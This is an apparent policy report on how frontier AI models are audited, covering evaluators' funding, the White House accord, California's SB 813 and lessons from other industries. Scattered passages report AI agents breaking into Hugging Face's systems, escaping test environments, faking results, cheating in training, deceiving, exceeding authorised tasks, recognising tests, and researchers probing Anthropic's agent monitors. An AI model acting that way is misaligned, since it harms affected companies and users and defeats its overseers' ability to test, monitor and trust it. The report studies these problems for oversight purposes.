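| AVERI | Refuses it from frontier AI companies and their executives, but has accepted donations from other employees | Accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Foundations, individuals and an AI insurance start-up |
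| Epoch AI | Accepts it, for example from Google | Not stated | Mostly grants and donations |
| Booz Allen | Works for clients | Not stated | Fees and contracts |
| Government institutes | None | Access by agreement with developers | Taxes |

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts such donations. The change removes one possible source of influence but also a source of money, and Barnes also said that a shortage of money limited METR's recruiting while AI companies' salaries were soaring.

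The credits in the table pay for use of a company's models, which evaluators need in large quantities. Credits can't be used to pay salaries, so they are a weaker inducement than a fee. But evaluators need the owner's permission to test an unreleased model, however well funded they are. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can deny it access next time, even if the evaluator refuses cash.

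Evaluators are small compared with the companies they examine. METR's website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. According to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a target of $13 million to fund 14 people for two years. That target is about $460,000 per person per year. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says no donor provides a majority of the institute's funding. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI systems and, like the car insurers that fund crash tests, could lose money if a check missed a fault.

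### AEF-1, a minimum standard for evaluators

AEF-1 is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which also wrote the open letter on embedded evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and what it must disclose about both. Disclosure lets readers allow for a developer having supplied the credits or limited the questions, much as a regulator can give less weight to a drug trial sponsored by the drug's maker, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

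AVERI staff helped to write AEF-1, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". A stricter standard would specify, for example, when a company should tell auditors how it trained a model, and whether they should work on the company's premises or on laptops it issues. *Frontier AI Auditing*, an earlier paper by Brundage and 47 co-authors (2026), proposed four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. Each higher level requires more access, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains. At the lowest level, an auditor may see little more than a customer does.

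### An inquiry that ran on OpenAI's credits

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two employees of the non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, also a non-profit, investigate at its offices for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

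According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but $400,000 is almost as much as AVERI planned to spend on one employee in a year. Few non-profits could pay that much for every incident, so for now the choice may be between an inquiry that the developer subsidises and a much smaller one.

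The investigators sorted the evidence using a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. If models in a family share faults, the assistant could overlook or misdescribe the behaviour under investigation. Investigators can guard against this by reading samples of the records themselves, but the arrangement is still odd, because an accident board would not normally use a sister system of the failed one for this work.

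The payer did not control everything. The investigators used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had coordinated. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. The disclosure was better than in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted.

The main limit was the subject matter. MINT reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI on 29 July excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training and what could be done about it. OpenAI published its own account of these matters on the same day as METR's report. It said that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI. But outsiders did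 not check this account, which covers the information most useful for preventing a repeat.

METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and for them to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, and METR could investigate only within limits OpenAI had agreed to.

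### The test Google could not see

AVERI's work for Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 addressed the difficulty of keeping test questions secret from a model's developer. An evaluator usually tests a private model through the owner's interface, which reveals the questions to the owner, who could then train a model to do well on them. Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness when it wrote software to recognise a published emissions test. The developer could instead give the evaluator the weights, the numbers that make up the model, but developers almost never do so because weights are their most valuable secret.

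AVERI and its partners ran the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that neither AVERI nor Google could look into. Both approved the programs in advance. Google supplied the encrypted model, and AVERI supplied the encrypted questions, which came from an unused set kept by MLCommons, an industry consortium. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. The extra computing cost was under 5 per cent, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

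The trial tested a method on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was small and cheap and had been on sale for a year. AVERI still had to trust the company it was checking, because some of Google's code was too complicated to open to inspection and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. The trial was much narrower than an audit of how Google DeepMind manages risk.

Brundage said AVERI took no payment. The evaluators gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score for the model, so the public learned how the test worked but not how the model performed. Unpaid evaluation can evidently leave the public as uninformed as paid evaluation if the terms let the developer keep the result private.

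### Short visits, and findings that stay private

Outside evaluators get much less time than inspectors in older industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors stay at a plant for years, whereas METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. In another exercise, published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that more time would have turned up more vulnerabilities.

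Apollo Research argues that testing also happens at the wrong time. In a July 2026 essay, which MINT summarises, it says it expects signs of hidden goals to appear partway through training and then disappear before the final version, the one that everybody tests. It wants outsiders to see intermediate versions, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but Anthropic's experience gives its argument some support. Anthropic has disclosed that its checks did not catch every problematic training environment before the company trained on it, and that it had not measured how well those checks work.

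Developers publish some unflattering results and sometimes let others publish them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Outsiders cannot tell what share of bad results reaches the public, because they do not know how many evaluations take place. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that details of unreleased models, including which developer is involved, go only to the researchers working on them, who use code names. This secrecy is reasonable and probably a condition of access, but it means that AI has nothing like the drug-trial registry to show which tests took place.

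No outside evaluator can delay a release. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before it went on sale, but the only sanction it had was to publish its findings. Developers still hold the power to stop work, and one of them used it in the autumn of 2026.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the *Wall Street Journal* had found the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

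OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The Future of Life Institute had asked in July for checks before broad internal use. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

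No American regulator ordered the shelving or the pause. OpenAI's own tests, which it paid for, ran and judged itself, led to the decision, and they went further than the law required. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's testing was rigorous.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is still compatible with a concern for profit. Customers do not want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Like the owners of competitive nuclear plants, OpenAI may have judged that a breakdown would cost more than preventing it. The cost of waiting was also limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would do in the harder case of a model that customers liked and that endangered only strangers, or of what a developer with less money and a closer rival would do.

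### Staff who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

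Resignations are a skewed sample, because satisfied employees stay and seldom make news. But Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI turned its test results into public documents, and people who give up well-paid jobs to complain probably mean what they say.

*The New York Times*, drawing on company emails, reported that in the months before the break-in OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models, and that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Duball summarises the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the report is right, OpenAI rushed its tests in the first half of the year and shelved a model over them in the second. The payer had not changed, but the company had suffered a public accident in between. The submarine programme also tightened its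 checks after an accident, the loss of the Thresher.

An employee of an American AI company who is overruled about releasing a model cannot turn to a federal regulator with the power to stop the release, as the engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant could.

### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later reports list xAI's owner, SpaceX, as the signatory instead. The accord calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for anyone to inspect them. This resembles the argument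 for letting Boeing's engineers approve Boeing's designs.

The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
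| January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls and, if possible, convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The company chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the audit, since the published commitments mention no other source of payment. They also name nobody outside the company who must receive the findings. A committee of the company's own board reviews compliance, and the firms only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

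This is client-pays auditing with even less outside supervision than in Gujarat before the reform. Reports there at least went to a regulator that could close a plant, whereas here the only sanction is embarrassment. The companies have a deadline for hiring but none for finishing an audit. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), no one has defined the "critical areas" in which the companies promise to monitor their models. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association.

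Four weeks is also a short time to find six competent auditors. METR has a few dozen people, and AVERI describes itself as a think tank that runs pilot projects. When Brundage launched AVERI, he warned of auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Low-grade audits had already become common in Gujarat's market, where fees were too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

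The accord still adds some oversight. Most of the safety frameworks scored in 2025 provided for neither an internal auditor nor a senior risk officer, and the signatories have now promised an internal safety team and a review by the board. A company may also choose a strict auditor and publish the report, and it has some reason to do so just after a serious incident. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will go further, because developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of each one. California must certify verifiers by the start of that year. Brundage has suggested paying auditors from a common industry fund.

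### Are philanthropically funded evaluators neutral?

Some White House officials and AI executives doubt that the existing non-profit evaluators should get this work. Curi reports complaints that evaluators are too close to the companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Curi also reports complaints that some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to where it thinks they do the most good and considers AI catastrophe one of the most pressing causes.

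These complaints point to opposite errors. An evaluator with friends at the company might go easy on it, while one whose donors fear AI might exaggerate the danger or look only for the dangers those donors care about. Refusing company money does not prevent the second error. AVERI's funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation long associated with effective altruism. METR's funders include Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded.

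METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others in the field say that the research community has always been small and people who have worked at the leading companies are well placed to judge what models can do. NASA's borrowed launch engineers and Sandia's safety group also came from inside the organisations they checked, and their knowledge was a large part of their value.

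The experiments on forensic experts suggest that even honest people are at risk of bias, and evaluators funded by grant-makers are unlikely to be immune. But in 2025 METR reported that experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, a finding that an organisation trying to alarm people about AI would have had little reason to publish.

Outside testers have interests of their own. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and neglect, for example, how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software. The criticism may well be fair, but his firm sells evaluations. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) notes that in this growing trade, the companies under inspection pay the auditors. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's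 models. Rivals would have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to invent them, and few developers would willingly show a competitor an unreleased model.

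## Which features could transfer to AI developers

Six arrangements from other industries could make AI model testing more rigorous: a common pool that pays and assigns evaluators, an internal office that alone can waive safety requirements, numerical limits set by someone other than the tester, payers who lose money when a test is wrong, advance registration of tests, and outside investigation of incidents. Each worked under particular conditions, some of which frontier AI lacks.

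Gujarat's inspectors could check a pollution reading by sampling the same chimney again, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. AI developers also replace their best models within months, while airliner designs change over decades. A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Few people outside the companies have the skills to test the models.

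### Assigned evaluators, pooled fees and repeat tests

Assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool has the strongest evidence, because it has been tested in a randomised experiment. In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent when economists assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and repeated some of their readings. Experiments on forensic experts and accountants also support the arrangement, but nobody knows how much of the fall in Gujarat was due to the pool alone.

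*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper puts at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Even the smallest contribution would exceed the $6.5 million a year that the evaluator AVERI hoped to raise for 14 staff. Koivula and Tlaie would also move assessors to a different company after a set period. Rotation does little by itself. Audit firms in Gujarat filed false reports even though the state barred them from keeping a client for more than three years in a row.

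In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a similar scheme with a larger role for government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, and developers that opted in would pay fees to finance it.

California's SB 813 lets a verifier take money from the company it assesses, provided the price is a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result (final text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating these "independent verification organizations", and the first designations may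 come after that date.

| Scheme | Who would choose the evaluator | Who would pay | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed 2025) | The fund | Developers, through a common pool, and perhaps donors | No |
| Federal clearinghouse (proposed 2026) | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | No, the fees are opt-in |
| California's SB 813 (signed 2026) | The developer | The developer, at market rates | No |
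| White House accord (dates agreed December 2026) | The developer | Presumably the developer | They have promised to, but nobody can enforce it |

The ban on fees that depend on the result leaves most of the conflict of interest in place. A verifier that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer, and the developer can choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency. California's agency must set procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent their findings. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but the threat had little effect because nobody checked the auditors' readings.

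The companion law requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need in order to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly meets this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

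None of this provides repeat measurements, which Gujarat's permanent scheme also left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could have a second team repeat some tests, as long as the developer kept the exact version of the model the first team used.

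Repeat tests would expose invented figures but would be less useful for detecting small distortions, because results vary by chance. A model that misbehaves in 2 per cent of trials will do so about ten times in 500, but anything from 4 to 16 times would be normal. If the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better both times, both teams will get the same wrong answer, so a repeat test can check the tester's honesty more easily than the model's safety.

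A developer that wants a lenient auditor can stay out of a voluntary pool. Legislators could close this gap by having a fund or clearinghouse choose the auditor for compulsory audits, such as those that Illinois will require from 2028. On 6 December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests and warned that acting alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Foreign makers of medicines and cars already accept national approval rules to reach the British market, though an AI developer might be more willing to delay a launch there for a few months.

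Random assignment also needs enough qualified people to assign. Koivula and Tlaie note that some assessors may come from AI companies and hold shares they cannot sell for some time. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. These periods would reduce conflicts of interest but further shrink a small pool of experts, at least in the first few years.

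### An office that alone can waive requirements

The evidence for a technical authority consists of case histories, some of which the Columbia board chose because they had gone well. The most informative comparison is between new and old nuclear weapons. Bob Peurifoy of Sandia could refuse new weapons that lacked modern safety devices, but could only complain about the older ones. Every new design got the devices, while some old weapons stayed on alert without them for years.

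AI developers meet one of the conditions better than any outside body, because they employ most of the people who understand their models. An internal office would therefore avoid the shortage of outside testers. However, AI developers mostly do not meet the other conditions. Naval Reactors has stable requirements, a recorded reason for each one and a director appointed for eight years. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. The companies that joined the White House accord promised an in-house safety team by the end of December, but the published commitments do not give that team a protected budget or the power to refuse a waiver.

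Rapidly changing designs are less of an obstacle than they seem, because rules about containment, record-keeping and who may use an unreleased model can outlast many models, even though a limit on a model's score in a particular test may be out of date within a year. OpenAI, for example, now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If a technical authority were responsible for that rule, the manager of a training run would need the authority's written permission to connect a model to the internet.

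The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, supports attention to the stage before release. The ten gaps it lists in Britain's framework include weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models. The committee wants government to fill the gaps, whereas a technical authority would work inside the developer, but government and the authority could help each other. An inspector can learn more from a company that keeps formal records of its exceptions than from one that settles them in conversation.

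A chief executive who appoints the head of such an office can also replace that person or cut the office's budget, perhaps without outsiders noticing. The White House's proposed cut to NASA's technical authority at least appeared in a public budget. A rule could require a company to tell its independent directors and a regulator whenever it overrules the office, cuts its budget or removes its head.

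Outside auditors could then check how the office works by counting waivers and reading the reasons for them. Before the Columbia accident, NASA had waivers for most of the shuttle's worst hazards, and an auditor could have seen a problem without understanding the foam that struck the wing. This check also avoids the problem of models that behave well only in tests, because it examines the company's decisions rather than the models.

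### Limits set by someone other than the tester

The evidence on numerical limits is again case history, and it is mixed. The 1968 limit of a one-in-a-million chance of accidental nuclear explosion per weapon per accident created the need for Sandia's safety department, whose tests found faults in new warheads. The airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing's engineers rated a failure of the plane's flight-control software as less than catastrophic. A limit seems to help only if someone other than the manufacturer also decides which failures it covers.

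Engineers could work towards these limits because they could divide a weapon or an aircraft into parts, test each part many times and argue that the parts would fail independently. Nobody has a comparable way to divide up a language model. Developers can add separate safeguards, such as a filter on its answers and a monitor of its actions, and measure how often each one fails. But safeguards built from similar models may miss the same things.

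Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have skipped an earlier step, deciding how much risk from AI the public will accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found formal risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, with a design target far below it. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and elected institutions should decide which are acceptable.

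Starr's limit applies to individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of death. Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. Suppose an AI system had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that killed a million people. Averaged over eight billion people, that would add one in 800,000 to each person's yearly risk, which is one-eightieth of Starr's limit. Few governments would knowingly accept that danger, so limits for AI would have to cover both kinds of risk. Starr thought autocracies and armies rely too heavily on the societal measure, while democracies use a mixture.

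Khlaaf and Myers West reject some people's proposal that an AI system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than the average person it would replace, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. It is also more dangerous for a million copies of a model to make the same error at once than for one employee to make it once.

SB 813 lets testers set much of the standard they test against. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and the state agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must make these decisions, which is close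 to Starr's position.

The best argument against a numerical limit is that nobody could calculate whether a model met it. People can also trust a number more than they should, as they did with Arthur Compton's estimate of the chance that a nuclear test would destroy the world.

Regulators could instead set limits on things that testers can count, such as how many planted acts of sabotage a company's monitor misses or how often an agent leaves its test environment without permission. Meeting such limits would not show that the chance of catastrophe was low enough. Sandia could not measure its one-in-a-million risk directly either, so it set limits for separate devices that it could test. Regulators would also need to take some measurements in ordinary use, without notice, because models may recognise tests.

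### Payers who would bear the loss

Car insurers are the clearest example of a funder with money at stake that tests for the right things. Drivers of cars that did well in the insurers' small-overlap crash test were less likely to die in real frontal crashes, although staff at the insurers' own institute made the comparison. The evidence from nuclear power is mostly theory and case history. Reactor owners held one another to strict inspections because an accident at one plant could have closed them all.

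Industrial inspection has a similar origin in Germany. In 1865 a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection companies known as TÜV. The members owned the boilers and paid for the inspections, but each also stood to lose from a bad inspection.

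Boiler explosions and car crashes are separate events, and there have been enough of them to calculate a premium. AI has caused no catastrophe on which to base one, and a fault in one popular model could lead to claims in many countries at once. Koivula and Tlaie accept that this makes AI harder to insure than cars, and they want laws that clearly assign liability. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to hold explicit cover. Two of the 48 co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells such cover.

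Insurance encourages careful testing only if the developer would otherwise have to pay for the harm. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. A developer that has passed on its liability has little reason to pay for a test that an insurer would want.

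An early version of California's SB 813, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have rewarded developers of certified models with legal protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The law that Newsom signed instead makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive.

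The dropped provision would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Its removal leaves victims better off but makes voluntary audits less attractive to companies. Legislators could have kept the protection and prevented developers from choosing a lenient certifier by having the state assign one.

Developers could also insure one another, as reactor owners do through their industry pool. This would improve testing only if each member's premium depended on how careful it was. In Dubin and Rothwell's model of the reactor pool, a discount for owners who had installed safety systems sped up installation far more than raising every owner's premium did. An AI pool would therefore need inspectors who could judge how careful each developer was, and it would face the same shortage of measurements and qualified people.

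No pool is likely to be large enough for the worst accidents, so insurers would probably cap or exclude them and concentrate on ordinary claims, such as those for faulty advice or leaked data. This cover would still be useful, because ordinary failures also hurt people. Shavell's argument supports direct regulation for larger risks. The reactor owners' scrutiny of one another also depended on a regulator that could shut down their reactors. Britain has no regulator with such power over AI, and *Guardrails for growth* lists this as another of the ten gaps.

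### Registering tests and publishing the results

Statistical comparisons of drug trials give moderate support for registering trials in advance. The sponsor effect shrank as registration spread, but other practices were changing at the same time. Companies had a reason to register because leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. AI developers publish test results in their own documents, so no journal editor can reject unregistered tests.

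Selective reporting would be easy in AI because most tests are cheap to repeat. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 per cent of attempts. A test of 50 attempts has about an 11 per cent chance of showing two successes or fewer, which is less than half the true rate. A developer that ran the test ten times would have about a 69 per cent chance of getting at least one result that low. Publishing only that result would mislead readers about the model's danger, even if the test was run properly.

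A registry of tests could be limited to those that a company relies on when it releases a model or claims that a danger is low, much as American law requires registration of only certain drug trials. Developers run evaluations constantly during training, so a registry of every test would be useless. Before starting a registered test, the tester would record the model version, the number of attempts and the result that would count as bad.

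The test questions would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on them. The tester could file a digital fingerprint instead of the questions themselves. This is a short code calculated from the questions that would almost certainly change if anyone altered one. Outsiders could later confirm that the test had not changed after the results came in.

California's SB 813 would require each designated verifier to report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. The verifier may remove trade secrets and security details from the report, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. By contrast, the evaluator METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for the right to disclose redactions. However, the bill's requirement covers the verifier's annual report to the state and does not require anyone to publish audit results.

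Readers also need to know how much an evaluator could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

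A company could advertise its level as a safety badge, although the level measures how confident the auditors are, not how safe the model is. A report that finds serious danger could still be at level 2. Brundage and colleagues want each report to follow a standard structure that states the level separately from the conclusions. This would help careful readers more than customers who see only the number.

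Drug trial results also stay valid for longer than AI test results. A medicine is the same molecule ten years after its trial, but a developer can adjust a model, its software and its safeguards every week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, if a developer changed its monitoring system, any finding that relied on the old one would lapse.

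Publishing everything could also help attackers, for instance by showing which model gives the most useful advice on weapons. Developers could send such results in full to a regulator and publish only that the test took place and whether the model passed. The heads of the American weapons laboratories already follow a similar but stricter rule, since their annual assessments are secret but must reach the President unchanged.

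### Outside investigation of incidents

The case for independent investigators rests on a long series of accidents, with no comparison group. The National Transportation Safety Board found faults in both Boeing's and the Federal Aviation Administration's work on the 787's batteries. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia traced the accident from a foam strike back to the way NASA funded its safety staff. In these cases, the investigators were publicly funded, had access to the evidence and had no responsibility for approving the machine that failed.

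AI incidents are in some ways easier to investigate than aviation accidents. Agents leave detailed written records of what they did, and an investigator can run the same model again in the same situation, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. But the records and the model belong to the developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agreed the scope of the outside inquiry and supplied the credits it ran on.

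The break-in also raised the question of who must report such events. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten weeks later *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers as gaps. California already requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, according to StateScoop. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a serious incident should also trigger a new review by the auditor.

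Companies might respond to compulsory reporting by looking less hard for incidents or describing them more mildly. Aviation reduced this problem by letting pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator, usually without penalty. An AI scheme could treat companies and their staff similarly, but punish concealment heavily.

The law can protect investigation reports and still make developers pay for harm. In American lawsuits for damages, courts may not use air crash investigators' view of the cause, but victims can still use the factual evidence. An AI board could follow the same rule and publish the relevant records, after removing anything that would help someone repeat an attack.

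Staffing the board would be difficult, because the people who understand the models best often work for the companies or soon will. Onwurah's letter gave the British example of Matt Clifford, whom Anthropic had appointed to a global lobbying role and who intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it in AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Governments can still find outsiders if they look widely enough. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts to advise on AI in June 2026, though advising part-time is less demanding than reconstructing how a model went wrong.

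### Moving testing or development into the state

A government could also take over the testing, or build the most capable models itself. These proposals have very different consequences.

State testing of private models would resemble the FDA's review of drugs, except that officials would also run some of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute already has much of the expertise. But as *Guardrails for growth* points out, it is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will get access to a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. A legal right of access and the power to halt deployment would solve these problems.

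The United States may find it harder to keep a publicly funded testing body neutral. Public money would free testers from the developers but not from a president who wanted an early launch. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* have limited federal agencies' expertise and independence and exposed them to more partisan influence. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore prefer private auditors under federal supervision.

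Supporters of state development of AI often cite the Manhattan Project. Hatz found nuclear precedents behind many proposals for governing AI, including a government-led crash programme, an international inspectorate and a shared research laboratory. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and changes faster. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker said that early nuclear work took place in government laboratories, whereas companies are developing AI, and thought this partly explained why governments hesitate to regulate AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

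Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and shows what is unlikely to work. Most of the lessons that bear on testing are warnings:

- Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that a project that postponed its safety work until just before it succeeded would have little time for it, because rivals would be close behind.
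- Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's own deliberations. Peurifoy's late discovery of the accident reports at Sandia fits this.
- In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities in the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance.
- Ding found that countries can share complex safety technology only when they trust each other, because sharing exposes sensitive information. This is a problem for the idea of American and Chinese developers reviewing each other's models.

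A government running its own project might also be more tempted to rush. Stafford and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because competitors then deploy less mature systems sooner. They also found that races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Private developers face the same pressure, but a government that owned the project would be judging its own system.

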